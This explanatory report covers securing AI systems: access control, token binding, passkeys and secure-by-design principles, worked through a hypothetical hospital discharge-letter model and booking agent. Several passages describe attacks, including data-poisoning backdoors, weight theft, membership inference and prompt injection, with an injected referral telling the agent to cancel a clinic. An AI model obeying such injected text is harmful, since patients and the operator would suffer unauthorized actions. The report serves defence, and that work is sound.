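# Authentication, access control and secure-by-design practice for AI systems

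## What in an AI system needs protecting, and who asks for access to it?

Authentication means proving that a person, program or machine is the one it claims to be. Access control limits what it can then read, change or run. Identity and access management (IAM) systems do both, and also record what each person, program or machine did. Secure by design is the related practice of making security a requirement from the first design decision, with safe settings as the default.

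An AI system needs authentication, access control and secure design because it is software, like any other, but some of what it contains is unusual. The trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The training data shape how the model behaves, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the behaviour without changing the code. Some AI systems are agents, programs in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and accounts, and these also request access to other systems.

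A hypothetical hospital group wants help with discharge letters, the letters doctors write when a patient goes home. It takes a language model that another organisation trained and trains it further ("fine-tunes" it) on several years of its own letters. Clinicians use the fine-tuned model through ward software, which sends rough notes to an API (an interface that accepts requests from other programs) and gets back a draft letter. An agent built on the same model reads each finished letter and books any follow-up appointment the doctor asks for.

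### What an attacker could take or alter

The letters are the obvious target, because a thief who copies them has names, diagnoses and medication for every patient in the set. Write access to the folder is also valuable, though less obviously. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes how an attacker who inserts or edits training samples can plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers bad behaviour whenever it appears in the input. This is called data poisoning, and it may require tampering with only a small share of the data. A batch of doctored letters might teach the hospital's model to omit the follow-up whenever a particular drug is mentioned. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from US and allied security agencies, links the accuracy of a system's results to the security of its data.

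The hospital also inherits whatever went into the model it started from. Developers of large models scrape much of their data from the web, and some published datasets are just lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy a domain on such a list and put new content there before the next developer downloads the data.

The code also needs protecting, including the scripts that clean the letters and run the training, and the outside libraries they depend on. NIST treats control of source code as a separate way to insert a backdoor, one that doesn't require changing any of the letters. Theft alone matters less, unless the code contains a password or key that gives the thief access to other systems or data.

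There are dozens of known ways to steal a model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware, outside the hospital's logins, limits and logs, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Memorisation is probably the worse problem for a hospital, because attackers can sometimes get a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, and a thief with the file can try as often as they like unobserved. Swapping the file for a tampered one is as bad as stealing it. In research that NIST cites, backdoors in a pre-trained model survived later fine-tuning, and in some cases extra safety training, so the hospital cannot rely on its own training to remove a backdoor from a model it downloads.

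An attacker who can only send questions to the API can still exploit the system in several ways. The easiest is to use the model at the hospital's expense. The attacker can also try to extract training data, or test whether a particular patient's letter was in the training set (*membership inference*), which would reveal that the person was a patient. They can try to copy the model from its answers, or send inputs designed to use up computing time and slow the service for other users. Limiting the number of queries makes copying harder, but NIST warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around such limits.

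Prompts and logs are easy to forget. The system prompt is the set of instructions a developer puts before every request, and an attacker who extracts it learns which rules the model has to follow. The logs contain the notes clinicians typed in, so they are a second store of patient data, which the hospital may well guard less carefully than the first. Anyone who can edit the logs can also hide evidence of attacks on the other assets on this list.

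The last things to protect are the agent's tools, which are an account in the booking system and the ability to message patients. An attacker who gets access to them mostly gains the power to act, for example by cancelling appointments or writing to a patient from the hospital's real address.

### Who asks for access

Security engineers call anyone or anything that can hold access a *principal*. At the hospital, the largest group is the clinicians, who are in effect the API's customers. Data engineers prepare the letters, machine-learning engineers train and test the model, and a contractor looks after the booking software for a few months. Several principals are programs: a nightly job that copies new letters, the training job, the server that loads the weights and answers requests, and the agent.

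Identity and access management (IAM) was developed for the people on that list. In Computer Weekly's *Navigating the AI access control minefield*, Aditya Sood of the networking company Aryaka says its core assumption is that identities are "known, bounded and relatively stable". That assumption fits a cardiologist but fits an AI agent poorly. NIST's terminology has a similar focus on people. Its digital identity *Glossary* defines a *subject* broadly enough to include devices and software, but adds that a subject in NIST's guidelines is a natural person.

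Sources disagree somewhat about how new the problem of agent identity is. NIST, in a post on the subject, calls many of the problems the same ones that have plagued identity systems for decades. Sharing a password, for example, is a bad idea for people and programs alike. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a problem that arises less often with ordinary programs. Agents frequently act under a user's own identity, so the service they connect to cannot tell the agent from the user. Proper delegation, in which a user passes on part of their authority and the agent remains identifiable as an agent, needs its own mechanisms.

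The phrase "logging in" covers four separate jobs. Suppose a cardiologist opens the letter-drafting software and enters a staff number. This is identification, which is only a claim about who the user is. The cardiologist then touches a hardware security key to back up that claim, which is authentication. Next comes authorization, in which the software checks whether this cardiologist may draft a letter for this patient. Finally, the software records who asked for what, and when, so that someone can audit it later.

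Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, pose separate questions about each of these jobs for agents. The separation is worth keeping because each job can fail on its own. A thief who logs in with a stolen password has defeated authentication. Giving a trainee administrator's rights is an authorization failure, even if the trainee logged in securely.

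The usual rule for authorization is least privilege, which means each principal gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. For the hospital, that means roughly the following.

| Asset | Principal | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | Nightly copy job | Read new letters, add them to the training folder |
| Discharge letters | Data engineers | Read and correct them while preparing a dataset |
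| Discharge letters | Training job | Read, during a training run only |
| Training code | Machine-learning engineers | Read, and propose changes that a colleague approves |
| Weights | Training job | Read the starting model, save a new version |
| Weights | Model server | Load the current version |
| API | Clinicians | Send notes and receive drafts for their own patients |
| API | Agent | Send a finished letter, receive the follow-up it calls for |
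| System prompt | Machine-learning engineers | Read, and propose changes that a colleague approves |
| Logs | Model server | Add entries, never edit them |
| Logs | Auditors | Read |
| Booking system | Agent | See free slots, book for the patient named in the letter, send the confirmation |
| Booking system | Contractor | Maintain the software until the contract ends |

No person in the table needs to copy the weights, and the clinicians, though numerous, don't need access to the weights or the training folder. The agent's entries are the hardest to get right. A letter might include a request for a scan, an interpreter or transport home, and the agent would need another permission for each. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed, but they don't answer the question.

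### Signatures, certificates and tokens

Most modern ways of proving identity over a network rely on digital signatures. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature *s* from a message *m*. Anyone with the public key can check that *s* belongs to *m*, but nobody can feasibly produce a matching *s* without the private key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed since it was signed.

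A signature does not hide the message or stop a replay attack, in which an eavesdropper records a signed message and sends it again later. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe the standard defence against replay, a *challenge-response protocol*. The server sends a random value, the laptop signs it with the private key and returns the result, and the server checks that result with the public key. The laptop never sends the private key, and a recorded response will not work later because the server sends a different value each time.

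A certificate shows whose public key it is. In this document, a certificate authority, an organisation whose own public key everyone already has, signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The hospital's computers can then accept a certificate from a machine they have never connected to before. This relies on the authority having checked the statement before signing it.

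Logging in again for every request would be slow, so after a successful login a server usually issues a token, a string of characters that stands for the access granted. The common kind is the *bearer token*, which anyone who has it can use. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specified bearer tokens for OAuth, the widely used standard by which one program gets limited access to another.

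*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, lists several ways tokens have leaked, including Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, and a token theft involving the code-hosting site GitHub. Jacob Connell of the security firm Quorum Cyber told Computer Weekly that in traditional systems anyone holding a token could replay it until it expired, sometimes for days, without the platform checking whether anything had changed. The problem is old, but NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse only in September.

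Proof of possession ties a token to a key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it. In the DPoP scheme, a program signs its request for a token, and the server binds the new token to the program's public key. The program then sends the token with a fresh signature in every request. The signature covers the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier, and a *hash* (a short fingerprint) of the token. The receiving server checks all of these and confirms that the signature comes from the key bound to the token.

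Fett and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this protection. Malicious code running inside the legitimate program can make that program produce signatures. It can even collect signatures dated in the future and take them away for later use, unless the server requires each one to include a value the server has just chosen. They think there is most likely no feasible defence at this level against misuse from inside the running program, other than keeping the malicious code out.

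### Prompt injection

An attacker may not need to run any code inside an AI agent to control it. Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow the attacker's instructions and placed where the model will read it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview.

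Discharge letters are exposed in the same way, since a doctor may paste in part of an outside referral. Suppose the pasted text includes an instruction to cancel every appointment in the clinic that week. If the agent follows it, the request goes out under the agent's own identity, with a valid token and signature. If the agent's account has permission to cancel appointments, the booking system's checks won't block the request.

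The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing the typed text to the database in a form it can never treat as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of a word, unrelated to access tokens) from all the text in front of it. Developers can train models to favour the real instructions, or mark off the untrusted text, and both help somewhat. Filters that look for known phrases are weaker, because an attacker can always reword the attack. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

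Security engineers have long called this general pattern a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its wide access for a person who lacks that access. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The hospital's risk therefore depends heavily on the agent's booking permissions in the table. If the agent can only book a slot and send a confirmation for the patient named in the letter, a hostile line of text can cause a wrong booking or a misleading message to that patient. If the agent can also read all records and send email anywhere, the same line could cause it to send other patients' records outside the hospital.

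## What does secure by design ask for before an AI system is built?

The hospital can limit what a hijacked agent does by narrowing its permissions, and the easiest time to do this is before anyone has built the agent. Secure by design applies that reasoning to the whole system. The idea is much older than AI security. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer listed five principles in 1974, based on experience with Multics, an early computer system that many people shared. A year later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, expanded the list to eight:

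- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the protective code small enough for people to inspect line by line.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- **Complete mediation:** check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- **Open design:** rely on secret keys, never on attackers' ignorance of how the system works.
- **Separation of privilege:** where feasible, require two keys, which different people or programs can hold.
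- **Least privilege:** give each program and user only the access the job needs.
- **Least common mechanism:** minimise the machinery that all users share, since any shared part can leak information between them.
- **Psychological acceptability:** make protection easy enough that people routinely use it correctly.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. A secure system has to prevent all unauthorized use, and to prove that it does, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Following the principles tends to make flaws fewer and less serious. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of one as a warning that the design needs a careful second look.

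Governments took up the idea in 2023. The main statement is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies published for companies that make software. An update that October, which The Title Report summarised, expanded on principles that include taking ownership of customers' security outcomes and "radical transparency". In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA issued guidelines for secure AI system development, which 19 international partners endorsed.

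The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on those guidelines. It is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, then adopted nearly the same text as a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard assigns most duties to particular roles. The hospital has three of these roles. It is a developer because it adapts a model, a system operator because it runs one, and a data custodian because it controls the letters.

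*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, offers more specific advice. The guide lists individual controls for algorithms, data, computing equipment and staff. It separates baseline controls, which every system needs, from extra ones for each phase of the system's life.

### Listing assets and modelling threats

Under EN 304 223, the hospital first has to write down what problem the system will solve and what security risks come with it. This can rule out some designs. Discharge letters are text, so a model that also reads images would give attackers another way in for no benefit, and ETSI tells developers to manage the risk from functions they don't need. The choice of starting model is hard to reverse, because the hospital would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the replacement.

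The next step is an inventory of assets and the connections between them. The hospital's inventory should include its letters, weights, prompts, logs and booking account. It should also include the link that the nightly copy job creates between the patient records and the training folder, since an intruder in one may be able to reach the other. ETSI also requires developers to keep non-public training data inside the training and development environments, so the team testing the ward software needs invented letters.

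To complete the inventory, the hospital must decide early whether to remove patients' names before training. Data custodians must make sure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data. A model can memorise that data, so the hospital would have to guard a model trained on named letters almost as tightly as the letters. Removing the names later would mean retraining from the original model and replacing every copy of the one trained on named letters. The origin of any public data is also hard to reconstruct after training. ETSI recommends recording at least the source and the time of download, because developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if they discover it at all.

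Threat modelling means working out, for each asset, who might attack it, how, and what the design should do about it. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized reading, unauthorized changes and denial of use, which is still a good checklist. They added that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. A first threat model for the hospital might look like this.

| Asset | What could go wrong | Design decision |
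|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | A data engineer copies the whole set | Engineers work in an environment that blocks downloads |
| Training folder | Someone edits letters after the nightly copy | The training job rejects any letter whose hash has changed |
| Weights | Someone swaps in a tampered file | The server loads only a version that two people have approved |
| API | Automated requests crowd out clinicians | Each account has a request limit |
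| Booking account | Hostile text tells the agent to cancel a clinic | The agent has no permission to cancel |
| Logs | An intruder deletes the evidence | Nobody can alter an entry once the server has written it |

ETSI names data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's outputs) as threats to include. The hospital has to repeat the exercise whenever it adds or changes a setting.

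RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* can speed up this work because it pairs each design control with the threats it is meant to reduce, but some of the pairings are weak. RAND lists training staff to recognise social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates a person, as a defence against prompt injection. That training won't help when the agent reads a letter with nobody watching. RAND also lists a firewall that looks for known attack signatures, which has the same weakness as a phrase filter. Hash checks are a sensible precaution against tampering with training data, but they won't catch a letter that someone doctored before the hospital computed its hash.

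### Boundaries, permissions and defaults

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and must be checked. The hospital has an obvious boundary between the ward software and the API. Another lies between the downloaded model and the training environment. Designers are most likely to miss the boundary between the agent and the booking system, because both belong to the hospital. But once the agent has read a letter containing an outside referral, a stranger may have influenced its requests.

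The hospital could therefore put a small conventional program in front of the booking system to check that each request is of a permitted kind and concerns the patient named in the letter. This arrangement fits the principle of economy of mechanism, since engineers can read a few hundred lines of ordinary code but cannot inspect a language model in the same way. Adding the program at the design stage takes little work. If the agent starts with direct access to the booking database, other features will come to depend on that access, and engineers will have to rewrite them before they can remove it.

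ETSI requires developers and operators to apply least privilege to an AI system's permissions on other systems, and to assess the risk of each permission. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* adds role-based access control, which assigns permissions to jobs rather than to named people, for starting or changing a training run. Separation of privilege suggests that one engineer should propose a new model version and another should release it.

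Each program also needs its own identity from the first day. If the copy job, the training job and the agent share one account while the system is a prototype, somebody will later have to find every script that uses the shared password, and nobody will be able to tell from the old logs which program did what.

Every permission needs a default, and Saltzer and Schroeder argue that it should be refusal because mistakes are then easier to notice. If the hospital forgets to grant a new ward access, a clinician complains that morning and someone fixes it. If the system instead allows everyone except people on a blocked list, and someone forgets to add a former employee, normal use may never reveal the error.

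If the checking program fails, the agent should stop booking and pass requests to a member of staff, because patients still need their appointments. Inconvenient logins can also weaken security, since clinicians who have to log in again for every letter may start leaving one session open for the whole ward. Launching with restrictive settings and relaxing them later is much easier than launching with open ones and tightening them, because tightening a setting interrupts people who have come to rely on it.

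### Logging and revocation

ETSI requires operators to log the actions of both users and the system, and recommends that developers keep a record of changes to system prompts. RAND advises storing logs where nobody can change them. The hospital has to decide early which events to record, since it can't investigate an event it didn't log. It also has to decide how much clinical text the logs should hold. One option is to record the clinician, patient number, time and model version in the main log, and keep the clinical notes in a separate store with tighter access and a short retention period.

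Logging helps only if the hospital can act on what it finds in the logs, by withdrawing a credential, stopping the agent or returning to an earlier model. ETSI requires a recovery plan and recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". To do that, the hospital would have to keep old model versions, their prompts and a record of which letters went into each.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that access is hard to revoke while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off immediately may cause severe disruption. If the hospital stops its agent halfway through a booking, the patient might have a slot but no confirmation. Designers can avoid this by making each booking a single step that either completes or changes nothing.

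A system that stores the results of earlier permission checks runs faster, but it will keep granting access after someone has withdrawn it unless the stored result is updated too. Long-lived tokens cause a similar problem. If the booking system accepts a token for a month without checking with the server that issued it, the hospital cannot quickly cut off a departing contractor. Changing this later means altering both the issuing server and every program that accepts its tokens.

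### A worked example: Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, so that its own staff would have no way to read users' data. A messaging company can deliver encrypted messages without being able to read them, but a model needs the unencrypted request to answer it. Administrators of an ordinary cloud service can reach such data during an outage through a remote shell, a command line on the live server. A criminal who steals an administrator's credentials can do the same.

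Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for the service:

1. **Stateless computation:** the service uses personal data only to answer the request, and keeps nothing afterwards, even in logs.
2. **Enforceable guarantees:** technical mechanisms enforce the privacy promises, without depending on outside components such as load balancers (machines that share out incoming requests).
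3. **No privileged runtime access:** staff have no interface that bypasses the protections, even in an emergency.
4. **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.
5. **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check the promises, and can check that the software they inspected is the software in use.

The user's device encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers, or *nodes*, can read it, and the load balancers never hold the keys. The request carries a single-use credential that proves it is valid without identifying the user. It also travels through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address. An attacker who takes over one node therefore can't steer a particular person's requests to it.

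The node deletes the data after responding. It encrypts its storage with a new random key each time it restarts, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Only measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the node.

Outsiders can check much of this. Apple publishes a fingerprint of every software release in a public log that it can add to but cannot secretly edit. Before sending a request, the user's device requires attestation, which is signed evidence of what software a node is running, and it won't use any node whose software isn't in the log. Apple also publishes the software itself, gives researchers a virtual copy of a node to test, and pays for important findings. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a version can be in use before researchers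 have seen it. Apple also releases source code for only some of the security-critical parts.

The research programme has exposed at least one serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the security firm's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, used Apple's virtual node to find a weakness in the start-up process that let an attacker write files with full administrator rights. Apple paid him $150,000, as Amir (2026) reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*. Open design worked here as Saltzer and Schroeder intended, because an outsider could find and report the flaw. The case also illustrates why they extended complete mediation to start-up. Attestation can confirm that a node is running the published software, but not that the software is free of mistakes.

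In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements but adds protections for hardware that Apple doesn't make. Apple maintains a tamper-evident list of every machine in the fleet. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Google Cloud worked with Apple on open-source software for the host machines, so outsiders can inspect that layer too.

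Google announced a comparable service in November 2025 (Yagnik, 2025, *Private AI Compute*). It also excludes shell access to the machines that run the models and uses outside relays to hide users' IP addresses. At launch, however, Google relied on an external auditor's validation of the design and left deeper independent checking for later. The security firm NCC Group carried out the reviews and found that the timing of traffic through the relay could identify users under certain conditions (The Hacker News, 2025, *Google launches Private AI Compute*). Google rated the risk low because traffic from so many users makes the signal noisy.

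Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes adding memory that is stored on the servers and available across a user's devices. Apple's nodes, by contrast, keep nothing after responding to a request. Stored memories may make an assistant more useful, but Google has to protect them for as long as they exist.

The hospital could adopt parts of Apple's design without building its own hardware. For instance, it could leave the remote shell off its model server and send only approved fields to the monitoring system. Full statelessness would suit the hospital less well, because its auditors need to know who requested each letter.

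### Whether the guidance works

An organisation can ignore the UK code without penalty, and standards such as EN 304 223 are binding only where a law or contract requires them. Organisations that follow them still have a lot of discretion. Developers must put "proportionate protections" on confidential weights, and operators may consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls. Two hospitals could both claim to comply while protecting their patients' letters very differently.

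Compliance is easier to measure than security. An earlier ETSI specification broke the 13 principles into 72 items that an organisation can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, and ETSI has separate guidance on assessing systems against the standard. An assessor can confirm that the hospital has a threat model, but it is harder to judge whether that model missed an important attack. The amount of guidance is another difficulty. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, warn that useful work on adopting AI can easily get lost among other publications on the subject. Their warning is about AI guidance in general, but it probably also applies to a small hospital team working through 13 principles and several RAND tables.

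Design work also competes with launch dates. Threat modeling visibly delays a product by weeks, while its benefit is incidents that never happen. Apple opened its service on Google Cloud as a preview while still phasing in its full protections over the summer. Google likewise launched Private AI Compute before the deeper outside checks were ready. If companies with that much money release first and finish the protections later, smaller ones will face at least as much pressure to do the same.

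The guidance offers little evidence that early design work reduces breaches. EN 304 223 does not estimate how many incidents its provisions prevent, and RAND's tables explain why each design control is relevant without measuring its effect. In the UK government's consultation, 80% of respondents were supportive, but that measures only opinion. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on experience, some of it discouraging. Attackers in test exercises had broken into many different general-purpose systems, and design flaws left ways around the controls even where security had been an important objective. A convincing test would compare breaches at similar organisations that did and did not do this work, and would have to account for careful organisations, which may also be better at detecting breaches.

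Defenders of secure by design can accept most of this. ETSI states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls their operators apply, and Saltzer and Schroeder promised only fewer and less serious flaws. CISA bases its case on who should do the work, arguing that end users carry too much of the burden of cyber risk and that software makers should treat safety as a foundation of the product. If a maker fixes an unsafe default once, thousands of customers don't each have to find and correct it.

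That argument is strong for defects a maker can remove, such as a shared default password, but weaker for prompt injection, which the supplier of the hospital's model can't fully prevent. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers can't resolve, so that operators can include them in their own threat models. The supplier's warning would give the hospital a reason to put the checking program in front of its booking system before the agent goes live.

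## How should people who work on AI systems log in?

A program that checks the agent's bookings won't stop an intruder who signs in as an engineer. That intruder can copy letters or propose changes to the training code without tricking the model. The hospital needs a login that keeps attackers out even after they have fooled a member of staff. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how little people can learn from reading an email closely. Yubico, which makes hardware keys, and Okta, which sells login services, showed 1,890 technology and security professionals two emails about a staff handbook, one written by a person and the other by an AI model. Only 36% correctly picked the person's.

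### What each login method stops

An attacker can guess a password, find it in a leak from another site, or collect it with a fake login page. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second kind of proof, usually that the user has a particular phone or key.

A code sent by text message stops someone who has only the password. But if the attacker persuades the mobile carrier to move the victim's number to another phone, the codes go there. An authenticator app avoids this by calculating each code from the time and a secret it shares with the server. Push approval replaces the code with a prompt on the user's phone to accept or refuse the login.

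None of these reliably stops a live relay, in which a fake login page forwards whatever the clinician types to the real one. The real site sends a code, the clinician types it into the fake page, and the attacker uses it before it expires. The app can't prevent this because it can't detect which site the clinician is looking at.

| Method | Attack with the password alone | Live relay through a fake page | Another weakness |
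|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Succeeds | Succeeds | People reuse passwords |
| Texted code | Fails | Succeeds | An attacker can take over the phone number |
| Authenticator app code | Fails | Succeeds | Malware on the phone may read the code |
| Push approval | Usually fails | Succeeds if the user accepts | An attacker can keep sending prompts |
| Passkey or hardware key | Fails | Fails | People lose keys and need another way in |

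### How a passkey login works

A passkey is a private key for one site, kept on a phone, a laptop, a hardware key or in a password manager. The technical standard for passkeys is *Web Authentication* (2026), from W3C, the web's standards body. FIDO2 is this standard plus the one that connects browsers to separate hardware keys.

When a clinician registers, the device creates a key pair for the hospital's site. It keeps the private key and sends the hospital the public one. A later login has six steps:

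1. The hospital's server sends a fresh challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device that holds the passkey, along with the address of the page asking for it. The page cannot substitute a different address.
3. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
4. The clinician touches the key, or unlocks the device with a PIN or fingerprint.
5. The device signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
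6. The server checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

Suppose the clinician clicks on a link to a convincing copy of the login page at a slightly different address. The attacker fetches a genuine challenge from the hospital and passes it on. At step 3 the device finds no passkey for the fake address, so it has nothing to sign with. *Web Authentication* also includes the requesting site's address in every signed response, so if a faulty device signed anyway, the response would contain the fake address and the hospital's server would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address without invalidating the signature.

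If the hospital also accepts a password and a texted code, the attacker may still get around the passkey by using the fake page to say that passkeys are unavailable and ask for those instead. To get the full benefit of passkeys, the hospital has to turn off the weaker methods. Few services have done this for their customers, although LY Corporation has set a deadline of spring 2027 for Yahoo Japan users (Muncaster, 2026, *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*).

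Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync between a person's devices through a cloud account. A synced passkey is easier to recover after someone loses a phone, but an attacker who takes over the cloud account may be able to obtain it. Both kinds depend on signature algorithms that a large quantum computer could eventually break.

### Evidence from real attacks

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed comparison of login methods. The researchers, from Google and New York University, identified attackers' attempts to enter Google accounts in early 2018, then checked which extra proof Google had demanded and whether the attacker had supplied it. The sample contained 300,000 demands to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had targeted particular people. The prevention rate is the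 share of demands that attackers did not pass.

| Extra proof | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |
| Texted code | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Authenticator app code | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Push prompt | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Both of two attempts |

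Push prompts did better than texted codes, perhaps because Google's prompt shows the location and type of the device trying to log in. Any advantage app codes had over texted codes against phishing was within the margin of error.

The perfect score for security keys rests on very few cases. Google's *New research* (2019) also reports that nobody who used only security keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation, but it doesn't give the number of such users. The address check is a better argument for keys because it doesn't depend on a sample.

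The rates for individual methods also slightly overstate how well each one works, because an attacker who skipped one login challenge to look for an easier one counted as stopped. When Doerfler and colleagues instead counted accounts that a phisher entered at any point, they found that Google's system as a whole had prevented 92% of the attacks.

Microsoft has studied workplace accounts, which are more like the hospital's. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) started from suspicious activity over five months of 2022. Specialists reviewed accounts by hand and confirmed 1,525 break-ins to accounts with MFA and 15,195 to accounts without it.

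The reviewers could check only a fraction of all accounts, so the researchers used random samples to estimate what share of break-ins the review had caught. They divided each count by that share, with a small correction for bias. This gave about 59,000 break-ins with MFA and 7.1 million without, or 0.0079% and 1.0071% of accounts. The reduction in risk is therefore 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%.

The scaling-up is a minor concern, since halving the larger estimate would still leave a reduction of more than 98%. A bigger problem is that nobody assigned MFA at random. Organisations that turn it on probably take other precautions too, and these may account for some of the 99% reduction.

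A second part of the study partly avoids this problem. It followed 7,861 MFA-protected accounts whose leaked passwords attackers had definitely tried. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Texted codes failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's app failed just under 1% of the time. Meyer and colleagues describe texting as 40.8% less effective, which is easy to misread because both methods stopped more than 98% of attacks. The comparison did not include passkeys.

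Newer research mostly measures how many people use passkeys. For *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, surveyed 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. It found that 68% were deploying or testing passkeys for staff. At 57% of the organisations, however, employees still mostly logged in with a method that phishing can defeat, including 11% where they mostly used a password alone.

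Among organisations that had begun a rollout, 32% reported fewer phishing incidents. Respondents were judging their own projects and were not asked how many fewer incidents they had. Muncaster reports usage figures from Dashlane, a password manager whose customers used passkeys for 28% of their Google logins but only 8% of their eBay logins. People who pay for a password manager are probably keener on passkeys than most people.

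Passkeys seem to be easier to use than other sign-in methods. According to Business Wire, large companies in the FIDO Alliance reported that 93% of passkey sign-ins succeed, compared with 63% for other methods. Passkey sign-ins took 8.5 seconds on average, while other methods took 31.2 seconds. That difference would matter on a busy hospital ward, but the figures come from companies that mostly serve consumers at home.

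### Matching the login to the job

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of its 2025 guidelines, sets out three strengths of login, which it calls AAL1 to AAL3.

| Level | Proof of identity | Resistance to phishing | Longest session | Idle time before logout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor, such as a password | Optional | 30 days | No set limit |
| AAL2 | Two factors | The service must offer it | 24 hours | 1 hour |
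| AAL3 | Two factors, including a private key that nobody can export | Required | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

Most time limits are recommendations, but the 12-hour limit at AAL3 is a requirement. A passkey that needs a PIN or fingerprint can satisfy AAL2 by itself, because it combines something the user has with something the user knows or is. A synced passkey cannot reach AAL3, because syncing exports the private key.

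ScrambleID's *What Are NIST AAL Levels?* notes that texted codes count towards AAL2 only as a restricted method. US federal agencies must use at least AAL2 wherever they make personal information available online, and their staff and contractors must use phishing-resistant logins. These are sensible minimums for a hospital too.

The hospital might apply the levels as follows. The data labeller, a new role, marks each follow-up in a letter so that the model can learn to find it.

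| Role | What a thief could do with the login | Level | Suitable login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Read patients' letters | AAL2, phishing-resistant | Hardware key with a PIN |
| Data labeller | Read many letters and mislabel them | AAL2, phishing-resistant | Passkey on a laptop the hospital manages |
| Engineer | Tamper with training code or data | AAL2 for daily work, AAL3 to change training data or release a model | Hardware key with a PIN |
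| Administrator who can export the model | Copy the weights | AAL3 | Hardware key with a PIN, on a computer kept for this work |

A hospital should give labellers as strong a login as other staff, even though labellers are often temporary and have a simple task. A labeller may open more patients' letters in a week than a cardiologist does, and wrong labels can poison the training data. Having labellers work only on invented letters removes the privacy risk but not the risk of poisoning.

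Logging in is hardest in practice for clinicians because they share computers. Of the organisations in the FIDO Alliance survey that reported technical or security barriers, 39% named shared devices. In a survey by Imprivata, which sells login products to hospitals, 60% of healthcare organisations said they relied heavily on passwords and 41% linked this to delays in care (Hospital Management's *Passwordless authentication at top healthcare IT leaders priorities report shows*).

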